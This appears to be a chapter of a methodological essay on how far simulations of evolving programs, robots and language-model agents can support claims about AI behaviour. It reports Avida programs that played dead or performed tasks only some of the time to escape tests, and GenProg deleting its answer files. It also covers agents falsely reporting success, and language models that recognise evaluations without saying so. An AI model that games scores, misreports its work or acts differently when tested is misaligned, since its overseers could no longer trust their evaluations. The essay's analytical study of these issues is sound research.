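Even that part of her contrast does not hold for language-model agents. Pilgrim's team wrote the rules of the arithmetic market, but nobody wrote the billions of numbers inside Claude Sonnet 4.6 or can yet trace most of its behaviour back to them. By Morgan's standard, a population of such agents is more like a laboratory full of people than like an economist's model.

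### Candidate explanations

Huneman (2014), in *Mapping an expanding territory*, expects less from simulations than Pennock does. In nature, selection may act on genes, organisms and whole groups at once, alongside other processes. A simulation contains only the processes that its program defines. Huneman calls these "pure possible processes", pure because they run without the usual mixture, and possible because the simulation can't show whether they occur anywhere else. A simulation can show that such a process is enough to produce a pattern. In his view, the process is then a candidate explanation for the same pattern in nature, but that explanation still needs independent evidence.

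Craig Reynolds's "boids" of 1987 are moving points that each follow a few simple rules, such as matching their neighbours' direction and avoiding collisions. Together they look much like a flock of starlings or a shoal of fish. They show that a flock needs no leader, but not that starlings follow Reynolds's rules, because many other sets of rules could produce the same movement.

Simulations can also compare possible causes of a behaviour. Suppose a company's agents falsely report success in 80 percent of the cases they fail to solve. Investigators simulate two possible causes separately, 100 times each. Selection, which copies the prompts that close the most cases, produces at least that much false reporting in 60 runs, and a mutation bias in the rewriting of prompts does so in 15. The observation is therefore four times as likely under selection as under mutation bias. If the investigators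 had thought mutation bias four times as probable beforehand, they should now consider the two equally probable. Both explanations may still be wrong, because the real cause may be one that nobody simulated. For example, the company may have retrained its model on customers' ratings, which would have produced the pattern in 90 runs out of 100.

Chance should usually be one of the candidate explanations. In the 1970s, Gould and his colleagues simulated species that branched and died out at random, without selection. The resulting groups grew and shrank much as real groups of fossil animals did, including brachiopods, a kind of shellfish. Such a pattern is therefore poor evidence of selection. The neutral control in the arithmetic market served the same purpose as these simulations.

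Huneman separates weak simulations, which test a hypothesis about the world, from strong ones, which explore what a kind of process can produce without reference to any particular target. "Strong" refers to a simulation's generality, not the quality of its evidence. He counts Ray's Tierra among the strong ones. Müller and colleagues cite Tierra in support of a forecast about AI, which treats an exploration as if it were a test. Tierra is a legitimate source of hypotheses about AI, but the forecast still has to be tested.

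### The lure of artificial worlds

Bullock, in *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds*, goes further and denies that such worlds provide empirical data about the real systems they resemble. He takes an example from the complexity scientist John Casti, who proposed to find out whether a Super Bowl result was a fluke by replaying the match many times in a video game. The replayed results would depend on what the game's programmers believed about the two teams.

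Bullock argues that how far to trust a simulation depends on how secure the theory behind it is. A program that works out whether a rug will fit in a room hardly seems like a model at all, because nobody disputes the geometry. A program that predicts whether the owners will like the rug is much less secure, because there is no accepted theory of taste. A simulation of evolving deception is closer to the program about taste, because no accepted theory yet explains when AI agents will deceive people. Silverman and Bullock (2004) similarly complain that artificial life researchers never agreed on why their programs should count as evidence about life, whereas early AI researchers at least had an explicit hypothesis connecting running programs to real intelligence.

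Bullock also explains why these worlds tempt people. A programmer can get interesting behaviour out of a simulation long before anyone knows what causes it, whereas a theorist who solves equations by hand usually understands the solution by the time they reach it. Explaining the simulated behaviour then takes much more work than building the simulation did. Lenski and colleagues did that work for EQU by replacing the successful program's instructions one by one. A society of language-model agents can be even easier to build, but a model with billions of parameters has too many parts to replace one by one.

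Bullock does think artificial worlds can help develop theory. In 1973, the biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price used a simple computer program to work out their first model of animal fights. Within a year Maynard Smith could analyse similar models mathematically, and this work produced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy.

Bullock and Pennock disagree less than they appear to. A run of Avida provides facts about a real population of programs, so it can refute any general claim about evolution that covers such a population. For example, the 23 populations that evolved EQU disprove the claim that random mutation and selection can never build a function that needs 19 instructions. Bullock's warning applies when someone argues from those programs to conclusions about lions, companies or AI agents. The strength of that argument depends on how closely the programs resemble the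 thing in question.

### When object and target are both software

Parke rejects a literal reading of the materiality thesis in biology. On that reading, nearly every experiment would match its target, because all organisms consist mainly of the same six elements. The same reading would make Avida an excellent guide to AI agents, since both are software on silicon chips.

An Avida program and a language-model agent differ in most of the ways that matter to behaviour. The program has a few dozen to a few hundred instructions, and everything it can do beyond copying itself evolved in Avida. The agent gets most of its abilities from training on human text, before anyone selects its prompt. Mutations in Avida replace one instruction with another at random, whereas a language model rewriting a prompt usually produces another sensible prompt. The agent can also read a description of how people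 will score it and plan accordingly. The programs that did worse when tested could not do this, and became fitted to the test only through mutation and selection.

But some conclusions don't require this resemblance. Hitchhiking depends on copying each individual's inherited material whole, as happens with Lenski's bacteria, Avida's programs under standard settings, and the prompts in the arithmetic market. If developers instead cut useful lines out of one prompt and paste them into another, they will often leave a useless phrase behind. To predict how long odd phrases survive in prompts that a script copies whole, it may be better to study a flask of bacteria than a population of language models that swap lines.

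Whether agents will hide their failures depends on their abilities and training, so a simulation meant to predict this has to use language models. Results from one language model may still not hold for a similar one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are the same kind of system, yet they moved in opposite directions in the donor game.

Using real language models also reduces the purity that Huneman values. Avida's program defines every process at work in it, whereas a language model brings in whatever it learned in training. Pilgrim's neutral control measured one such influence, the bias in how the model rewrites prompts, but an experimenter can only control for influences that somebody has thought of.

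How closely a simulation matches real deployment also depends on how it pays its agents. The arithmetic market used a commercial model that companies could deploy immediately, but paid its agents by rules that no company is known to use. A study could have the opposite fault, with realistic payment rules but agents far simpler than the real ones.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Much of the dispute over these experiments comes from treating different claims as one. The claims below need different evidence, and a study can support some without supporting the others.

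| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This can happen | One run, after checks for bugs and a direct measurement of the behaviour |
| This is what caused it here | Repeated runs that differ in one factor, with a neutral control if the factor is selection |
| This is how often it happens here | Many independent runs from a fair sample of starting points |
| This will happen elsewhere | Observations of the target, and predictions about it that could fail |

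Showing that something can happen requires the least evidence. Ofria's programs were far too simple to intend anything, yet they prove that selection can produce programs that behave differently when tested. A program can therefore defeat a test without scheming. The same run doesn't show that a population of language-model agents can evolve this trait, because it didn't include any such agents.

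To find the cause, the experimenter has to change something and repeat the run. Lenski and colleagues withdrew the rewards for simpler functions, and EQU stopped evolving. Pilgrim's team changed only how the agents were rewarded. The donor game had no neutral control, so its results don't support a causal claim about selection.

Estimating how often a trait evolves takes many runs. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, which is compatible with a true rate between about 32 and 61 percent. Misleading lights evolved in all 20 of Floreano's populations of unrelated, individually selected robots, but the true rate could still be as low as 86 percent. Both estimates apply only to runs with the same starting conditions, rules and length.

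Müller and colleagues' claim that selfish replication "reliably" produces cheating and deception is about how often this happens across many kinds of system. Tierra's parasites are evidence only that some behaviour of this kind can happen. Hendrycks's conclusion that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish needs the most evidence, because it is a prediction about what will happen elsewhere.

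More runs of the same experiment cannot supply that evidence. Ten thousand more populations in Avida would narrow the estimate for EQU to within about one percentage point either way, but would not help answer the question about AI agents. The evidence has to come from the target system. For the boastful customer-service agents, that means finding out how many companies copy prompts according to the number of closed cases, how often anyone phones the customers, and whether the companies also retrain their models or merge prompts from different sources. Researchers could then use the simulations to predict which of 50 companies will have the most false reports, record the predictions, and audit the companies' cases to check them.

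## Results that come from the setup rather than from evolution

Repeating a simulation guards against luck but not against a mistake in the setup, because every run contains the same mistake. Suppose a company's simulation counts every unanswered complaint as a solved case. Agents that ignore complaints will then spread in run after run, whatever the seed. Scientists call a result an artefact when it comes from a feature of the experiment that the real system lacks. If the company's real script also counts unanswered complaints as solved, the result isn't an artefact, and the simulation has correctly predicted what will happen.

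### Programs that exploited the experiment

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 27 surprising results from more than 50 researchers who evolve programs, robots or designs on computers. Many of these results were artefacts of the setup.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. A simulator calculated the forces on the aircraft and its pilot, and gentler braking scored better. Feldt expected slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, and they differed greatly from one another. He eventually traced them to an error in the simulator. Some of the software braked so violently that the force was too large a number for the computer to store, so the number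 rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. More runs on the same simulator would have made Feldt more confident in software that would wreck a real aircraft.

A simulator can also work correctly while the score measures the wrong thing. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first he scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and some creatures improved almost tenfold. Judged by the scores alone, they had become much better at jumping, but when he watched them, he saw that they had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

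A third case involved GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one experiment, it compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores though they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing. This is weaker evidence about selection than the toppling creatures are, because the deletion gave the other programs perfect scores too, so the program responsible gained no advantage over them.

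The case closest to the predictions about AI involves Charles Ofria's Avida programs. Ofria tested mutants and removed those that had improved, but some programs escaped removal by doing worse on the test inputs. Lehman and colleagues add that these programs stopped copying themselves altogether during the test. They also report that when Ofria made the test inputs as varied as those in the main world, the programs still got faster, because they had evolved to perform rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performs a task half the time has an even chance of seeming unimproved in the test, and if it survives, it can use the task to copy itself faster later. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and removing any program that became faster than its ancestors.

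Varying the test therefore caught the programs that responded to particular inputs, but not those that behaved inconsistently. A company that audits each new agent once, on a realistic case, could also miss agents that behave inconsistently.

These cases show that scores can be misleading, but they are also evidence about selection. Feldt's result was useless for landing aircraft, but it showed that selection spreads whatever raises the score, including behaviour that nobody wanted or imagined. Nobody programmed toppling or playing dead into these systems, so the cases also counter the suspicion that digital evolution only returns what its programmers put in.

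The collection by Lehman and colleagues doesn't show how often exploits evolve. They chose the examples from over 90 submissions for being surprising, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. The collection also contains only exploits that somebody noticed.

### Choices that act as assumptions

Even without bugs, an experiment's results depend on its designer's decisions. Each decision in the arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, for example, amounts to an assumption about real markets.

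| Choice | In the arithmetic market | How a real market might differ |
|---|---|---|
| What agents inherit | Only the system prompt | Companies also retrain models and pass on tools and memory |
| What the rules reward | Accuracy or brevity, never both | Customers may want both |
| Population size | 20 agents | In a larger population, chance eliminates fewer good variants |
| Length of run | 25 rounds | Traits that need several rare changes have time to appear |

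These choices are legitimate, since an experimenter has to choose something. But a different choice might change the result, so a reader could be wrong to treat it as a fact about AI agents in general.

Some choices in a simulation's setup are easy to miss. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated the prisoner's dilemma on a grid. Each square held a player that either cooperated with its neighbours or defected, then adopted the strategy of the highest scorer nearby. Cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely, which another researcher took as evidence that territorial life favours cooperation. All the players changed strategy at the same time, as is natural in a program that works in steps.

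In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance repeated the simulation but let at most one player change at a time, because animals and people have no common clock that makes them all change at once. Both versions started with a single defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators. With simultaneous changes, cooperators and defectors were both still present after 217 generations, but when at most one player changed at a time, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations.

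Huberman and Glance's reversal also depended on the choice of payoffs. Later simulations covered a much wider range of payoffs and found that timing rarely matters, whereas the rule by which players copy one another often does. Huberman and Glance were right that the original conclusion was fragile, but their result does not show that cooperation generally collapses when players update at different times. The donor game with language models also replaced half its agents at once, while companies change their prompts on different days. Replacing one agent at a time would show whether the timing affects the result.

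### What a language model has already read

Unlike a hand-written Avida program, which starts with no information about evolution, a language model has been trained on biology textbooks, studies of cooperation and novels about machines that turn on their makers. Any of these could affect how a population of agents behaves.

The clearest dispute over such results concerns a game in which pairs of language models repeatedly choose a symbol. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Ariel Flint Ashery and his colleagues found that whole populations settled on one symbol without central direction, as human groups do. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be reproducing training data about such games. They described the rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most models recognised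 a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the right strategy. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that unfamiliar symbols would solve the problem, because a model can still recognise the structure of the game.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) argues that recognising the game does not explain the result. When the researchers asked the models about the game, every model answered as if it had a single opponent. Players who followed the textbook advice and stuck to their first successful symbol would prevent a population from agreeing, because different pairs would stick to different symbols. Some populations of the model Llama 3.1 also switched from a symbol they had agreed on to another without outside intervention.

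That spontaneous switch is their best evidence, because it happened in one model and not in others. They also found that a small committed minority could overturn an established choice, but this is less convincing because it matches published experiments that the models may have read. They accept that contamination could spoil other studies, such as those using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In their informal tests, most models' answers cited the research literature as the basis for their choices.

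The same concern applies to the donor game, because researchers have long studied how reputation supports generosity, and the agents were told that the richer half would survive. But Claude became more generous while GPT-4o became less generous, which is some evidence that the models were not all reproducing the same expected result.

Stories about rogue AI could have a more direct effect. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different text. The models chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. For some of the scenarios, the researchers had generated documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which an AI system faced a similar choice. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text for the models in the last two rows of the table.

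| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Selfish prompts in an evolving population could therefore come partly from the model's training data. But extra documents about misaligned AI made no difference in the other scenarios, and after further training for safety and helpfulness, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in a market.

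Tice and colleagues have released their models, so an experimenter could evolve prompts on both the ordinary version and the version trained on little text about AI. If selfish prompts spread equally in both, stories about AI are probably not the reason. But the models are small and might rewrite prompts too poorly for the experiment to work.

### Tests that a model recognises

Unlike Ofria's programs, a language model may be able to recognise a test before any evolution. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

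Reading what a model writes is a poor way to tell whether it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 detected tests at a rate of 45.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test without being asked at a rate of 2.3 percent, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

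Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity using three families of methods, including classifiers like those in the six-model study. None consistently did better than chance, even though the model relied on conspicuous clues. This is compatible with the six-model study's result, because a classifier can separate test prompts from ordinary ones without showing whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test.

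Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which recognition changed how models acted, often for the better, and another in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on answers. If agents behave better when they recognise a test, a simulation will underestimate deception. Stories about rogue AI could have the opposite effect, and the two errors may not cancel out.

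### Playing the part

An agent may also do something harmful because the scenario invites it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming AI to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, where researchers often unwittingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. The paper criticises experiments that give a model a goal, leave an unethical act as the obvious way to reach it, and then treat that act as evidence of scheming. A model that convincingly plays a harmful role in such an experiment may be harmless outside it.

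The paper suggests checking whether the same behaviour appears under a harmless cover story. For example, a researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as often as it wavers between obeying and resisting a shutdown, the wavering is weak evidence of self-preservation.

This criticism applies to *Evolving Deception*, where neither bidder in the published example could truthfully offer what the client wanted. A useful control would keep the competition but include contracts that an honest bidder could win.

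The layout of a prompt alone can change how a model behaves. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt described each agent as strategic and wanting to maximise its payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when this description was a bulleted list than when it was a plain paragraph. The gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

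Sensitivity to formatting is a serious problem for experiments that evolve prompts. A model that rewrites a paragraph as a list may greatly change an agent's behaviour without changing the meaning of its instructions. If lists then spread through the population, an experimenter could report that selfishness had evolved when the prompts had mainly changed in format.

### What each safeguard can catch

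Researchers who use language models to simulate human societies face the same problems. The systematic review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) found that these researchers had not adequately addressed validation, the checking of a simulation against the real world. It warns that language models may make validation harder because they are so opaque.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a proposed procedure in which a simulation must first reproduce known experimental findings and then make new predictions. Reproducing known findings is weak evidence when they may have been in the model's training data, so the new predictions matter more. The paper also reports that most studies comparing simulated people with real ones found less variation among the simulated people. In a simulated market, a sales pitch that fools one customer might therefore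 fool nearly all of them, which would make selection for that pitch unrealistically strong.

Registering a prediction before the run stops an experimenter from looking through a hundred odd behaviours afterwards and calling one of them selfish. Ye and colleagues recommend also registering which settings the experimenter will vary and which results would still support the claim. But registration does not detect a faulty measure. Feldt could have registered the prediction that the measured force would fall, and his results would have matched it. Krcah found the toppling creatures by watching them, a check that didn't depend on the score.

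Concealing the rules, as in the arithmetic market, stops agents from adjusting their behaviour to what the market pays for. The agents could still have recognised the questions as a test. Before Donnelly and colleagues retrained their model, its reasoning identified a test question in 34.5 percent of sampled tasks from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, compared with 7.5 percent of ordinary user conversations. But both arithmetic markets used the same questions, so recognising a test probably does not explain the difference between them.

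Hiding all information about the market from agents also prevents them from planning, bargaining or colluding, and many of the feared behaviours require those abilities. An experimenter could measure how much the information contributes to the results by running the same market with informed and uninformed agents.

Varying the settings shows which choices a result depends on, which is hard to guess beforehand. In the study by Ye and colleagues, the format of an agent's description mattered greatly in some models, while the format of its record of past moves hardly mattered. Only some changes ought to affect the outcome. If deception disappears when customers start checking claims, the experimenter has learned where the result applies, but if it disappears when a paragraph becomes a list, the result depends on how the experimenter wrote the prompt.

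Experimenters can rarely test every combination of setup choices. Four choices with three settings each make 81 combinations, or 810 runs at ten runs per combination. Ye and colleagues sensibly advise starting with the choices most closely connected to the claim. But experimenters vary only what they recognise as a choice, and the timing of moves in Nowak and May's grid was easy to overlook.

Repeating an experiment on another platform can expose unsuspected errors. A simulator written independently of Feldt's would probably not have had the same overflow. Repeating an experiment on other language models is a less reliable check. Layout appeared to have a huge effect on cooperation in GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but none in DeepSeek V3.2, so a researcher who tested only some of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about language models in general. Models from different companies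 also train on much of the same text, so they may share whatever they learned from stories about AI. Results that appear in very different systems, such as hitchhiking in both bacteria and prompts, are more secure.

### Why five agreeing simulations may count as one

Suppose a claim about AI markets is as likely to be true as false, and a simulation supports it 90 percent of the time if it is true and 30 percent of the time if it is false. One supporting result raises the odds in favour of the claim to 3 to 1. Five supporting results raise them to 243 to 1, provided that the simulations err independently. But if all five rely on the same assumption, and that assumption alone determines whether they support the claim, they will all give the same result. The odds then stay at 3 to 1, no matter how many more such simulations researchers run.

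Several experiments with language models assume that inaccurate or dishonest output goes unpunished. In the market that charged for tokens, wrong answers carried no penalty. The clients in *Evolving Deception* never discovered that a bidder had lied, and the simulated readers in *Moloch's Bargain* chose between messages without any later consequences for a false one. All three experiments produced more inaccurate or dishonest output, but their results agree partly because they share this assumption. Another experiment without penalties would add little evidence that real markets will have the same effect. An experiment in which customers check some of the claims and stop buying from liars would add more, whatever the result.

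## Carrying results over to more complex agents

At least one result from Avida, called "survival of the flattest", has also been found in real viruses. When copying errors are frequent, a program that copies itself slowly but whose offspring usually survive an error can outcompete a faster one whose offspring usually don't.

The name comes from biologists' picture of a landscape where each possible genome has a location, and the height of the ground there is how fast that genome copies itself. A fast program that almost any error ruins stands on a tall, narrow peak, while a slower program that tolerates errors stands on a lower, broader one. As *Quasispecies Made Simple* explains, a peak is broad when many related genomes produce the same working organism, because an error then often replaces one working version with another.

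### When the slower copier wins

Suppose a fast program leaves 2 copies per generation and a slow one leaves 1.5. A copying error causes the fast program's offspring to fail 90 percent of the time and the slow program's offspring to fail only 20 percent of the time. Offspring that survive an error are as good as their parents.

| Share of copies with an error | Working copies of the fast program | Working copies of the slow program |
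|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 1.82 | 1.47 |
| 33% | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.35 |

The two programs grow at the same rate when a third of copies contain an error. When half do, the slow program outgrows the fast one by a factor of 1.23 per generation, so the ratio of slow to fast programs rises almost eightfold in ten generations. This is consistent with survival of the fittest. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that tolerance of errors is a component of fitness, just as copying speed is.

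Harris gives a smoother version, in which fitness falls away from the peak in a bell curve and mutations move offspring a random distance in every direction. The population then grows at the peak's height multiplied by

(2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where ν is the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the peak's width, and d is the number of directions in which a genome can vary. If the typical mutation is a tenth of the peak's width, ν is 0.01. With two directions, the population grows at 90 percent of the peak's height, but with 20 directions it grows at only 37 percent. Breadth therefore matters more for genomes with many parts that can go wrong.

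Claus Wilke, Jia Lan Wang, Ofria, Lenski and Adami found the effect in Avida. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) describes 40 pairs of populations. The two populations in each pair evolved from the same ancestor under the same rewards, but one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. Wilke's team had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the slower program won once the rate was high enough.

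The mutation rate at which the winner changes, called the critical rate, is much less dependable. In *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) repeated the competitions and traced part of the original result to the random priority that Avida gives each program for its first turn at the processor. Wilke's team had used one fixed set of priorities for each pair, whereas Comas and his colleagues drew a new set for every competition. The average critical rate rose from 1.39 mutations per genome to 2.05. For one pair it fell from about 3.5 to 0.5, and another pair showed no clear pattern. Comas and his colleagues found no general effect of population size, although another simulation study is titled *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*.

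Most of these critical rates are also higher than the natural rates of the viruses Comas and colleagues list, which are about one mutation per genome or lower. They concluded that the figure should not be applied to natural viruses.

### Tests in viroids and a virus

According to Energy Daily, Wilke's team thought that asexual bacteria under the same stresses would probably show a similar effect. The tests came several years later and used things simpler than bacteria.

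Codoñer and colleagues (2006) used viroids, small pieces of RNA that infect plants. In plants exposed to ultraviolet light, a slow-copying but highly variable viroid increased relative to a faster, less variable one. In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) call this result compatible with survival of the flattest, but say that direct proof requires showing that the winner depends on the mutation rate and measuring how much mutations harm each competitor.

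Sanjuán and colleagues competed two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus that had different histories and differed at 54 positions in their genomes. Under ordinary conditions, the faster-growing population won. When they added 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes copying errors, the faster population's advantage shrank as the dose rose, and above about 30 micrograms per millilitre the slower population won. A second chemical also shifted the competition toward the slower one.

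To measure the harm, they grew 24 lines from each virus and kept the lines so small that selection could hardly remove bad mutations. The average harmful mutation reduced the fast virus's fitness about seven times as much as the slow one's. Sequencing showed that the slow virus still carried more mutations than the fast one after treatment, so it was unlikely to be simply better at keeping the chemical out of its genome. Because the experiment used only two populations, it shows that the reversal can happen in a virus but not how common it is.

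Survival of the flattest carried over because it requires only that something copies itself with frequent errors, mostly from a single parent, and that some variants tolerate errors better than others. Avida's programs, viroids and viruses all meet these conditions, as do some artificial neural networks that copy themselves. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, lethal mutations became rarer and nearly harmless ones more common as the networks evolved. This is weaker evidence than Sanjuán's, because it shows a trend towards tolerance but not a slower variant winning a competition.

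A result that needs few features may still fail to occur when certain others are present. In another simulated system, described in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks beat those on flat ones in every competition but one. This may be partly because parasites were much more abundant among the flat populations.

Harris doubts that the biological model suits AI systems that design their successors, because it assumes that a mutation from one genome to another is as likely as the reverse. His formula needs that assumption, but the example with two programs doesn't. That example could apply to prompts that a language model rewrites each time they are copied. A long, finely balanced prompt may earn more than a blunt one but lose its advantage when rewritten, while "You are a silent calculator" would keep its effect under almost any paraphrase.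 Pilgrim and colleagues had every new prompt rewritten. If they copied half of the prompts word for word instead, blunt prompts should do less well.

### Robots that walk only in simulation

Engineers evolve robot controllers in simulation because real robots are slow to test, but they have long found that many of the winning controllers fail on the real machine. They call this difference in performance the reality gap.

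Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured the gap between simulation and reality on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Only two numbers in the controller could evolve, and the score was the distance walked in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best controllers averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the real robot. The real distances varied widely, with a standard deviation of 425 millimetres.

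The controllers had only two numbers to vary, so the researchers could map all the possibilities. They tested 5,500 controllers in simulation and another 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, but the real one seemed to have only one important peak. The simulator handled slipping feet badly and was unreliable for gaits in which the robot was often off balance. Selection tends to favour whatever the simulator overrates, including gaits that work only because of such errors, so the errors are worse in evolved controllers than in controllers picked at random.

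Better simulators help, but they run more slowly and are never exact. Another remedy is to add noise to the simulation. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey did this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* with the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. Controllers for avoiding obstacles and seeking light behaved similarly in simulation and on the real robot, especially when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. Noise acts much like frequent mutation, because a controller that works only under exact conditions scores lower whenever the conditions change slightly. But it is hard to know what noise to add for a robot with legs.

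Mouret and colleagues instead used tests on the real robot to estimate where their simulator was wrong. Every 20 generations, they ran the controller that differed most from the rest on the robot and compared its path with the simulated one. From these comparisons, a program estimated how accurate the simulator was for every other controller. Selection then favoured controllers that walked far in simulation and belonged to a type that the simulator modelled accurately. With about ten real tests, this method produced controllers that walked further on the robot than those from any other method tried, including one that evolved controllers on the robot itself with 20 tests. They did not match the best possible gait, which covered about 1,500 millimetres.

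Developers could use the same method with AI sales agents. If simulated customers choose which agents reproduce, selection will favour tactics that work better on them than on real people. Testing a few of the evolved agents on real people would show which tactics the simulation overrates. This helps designers more than forecasters. Someone designing a walking robot can discard any gait that the simulator gets wrong and use another, but a forecaster has to predict what will spread in a real market, including behaviours that the simulation handles badly.

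### What more capable agents change

An advanced AI agent differs from an Avida program or a simple robot in ways that undermine some results and leave others almost untouched.

Avida changes instructions at random, while an agent that redesigns itself makes changes for a reason. This mainly casts doubt on results about what evolution can't produce. The function EQU never evolved in the 50 populations that Lenski ran without rewards for simpler functions, but an agent that knows some logic could write it in a single revision. Results about selection may not carry over either, because, as Harris points out, an AI's successor may have little in common with it after even one generation. In that case, a company that kept only its most honest agents would not get more honest successors.

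The Lausanne robots could not learn during their lives, so behaviour could change only from one generation to the next. In most populations, robots therefore kept approaching blue lights that led them away from food. A robot that remembered a few wasted trips might stop following the lights within minutes, and misleading it would then bring no advantage. Findings about how long deception lasts and how much it harms the deceived may therefore not hold for agents that learn. The deceivers could learn as well, so it is not obvious whether the robot results overstate or understate these effects.

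Learning also makes it harder to separate an agent's experience from its inheritance. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompt, memory and skills without restarting its run. If a company copies such an agent together with its memory, the new agent inherits what the old one learned. A neutral control that copied only the original prompts would leave out this source of change.

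Selection favours strategies that do well now, whereas an agent with foresight can accept a short-term loss for a later gain. This weakens forecasts based on the 512-user study, in which assistants wrote their strategies before selection began and large groups did badly in all three games. Agents that saw a shared stock running down could propose limits on what each takes. Even with foresight, each agent would still gain by taking more while the others held back, so an agreement would need some way to detect and punish cheating.

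Tierra and the worlds of Bejjani and colleagues contain no selector, so they are evidence about AI only where people no longer choose what gets copied. Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument depends on whether people make that choice. Experiments with a scoring rule are closer to present practice, but their rule never changes, and a manager who saw accuracy fall from 37 to 10 percent would presumably change it. The final state of such an experiment is therefore a poorer forecast than its first few rounds. How much poorer depends on how soon the manager would notice the fall. If one round of the arithmetic market took a day and the manager checked accuracy every three months, the whole collapse could happen between two checks.

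An agent that can work out what its observers are looking for may behave well only during the test, which mainly weakens reassuring results. If deceptive populations recognised the test and behaved well nine times in ten, a hundred runs with no observed deception would put the upper bound on the share of deceptive populations at about 30 percent instead of 3. This error affects findings of harm less, although an agent may also misbehave in a test because the scenario encourages it.

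### Raising capability one step at a time

An experiment can check these arguments about which results may not hold for more complex agents. The experimenter keeps the selection rule fixed, makes the agents more capable in steps, and publishes a prediction for each step before running it.

The market that charged for tokens would be a good place to start. Accuracy collapsed there because Claude Sonnet 4.6 needs to write out its working to multiply large numbers. Before any selection, an experimenter can measure how accurate other models are with and without written working. Suppose the measurements came out like this:

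| Model | Accuracy with silent prompts | Accuracy with written working | Predicted accuracy after selection for short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 60% | About 5% |
| Medium | 10% | 95% | About 10% |
| Strong | 90% | 99% | About 90% |

The experimenter would then run the market ten times with each model. If the strong model ended at 50 percent, selection must have changed something besides answer length, and researchers would know at which step their explanation stopped working.

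The donor game showed that models differ in more than ability, so comparing models from different companies would mix the effect of capability with the effects of other differences in their training. The same model also has to rewrite the prompts throughout, or a change in mutation bias could look like an effect of capability.

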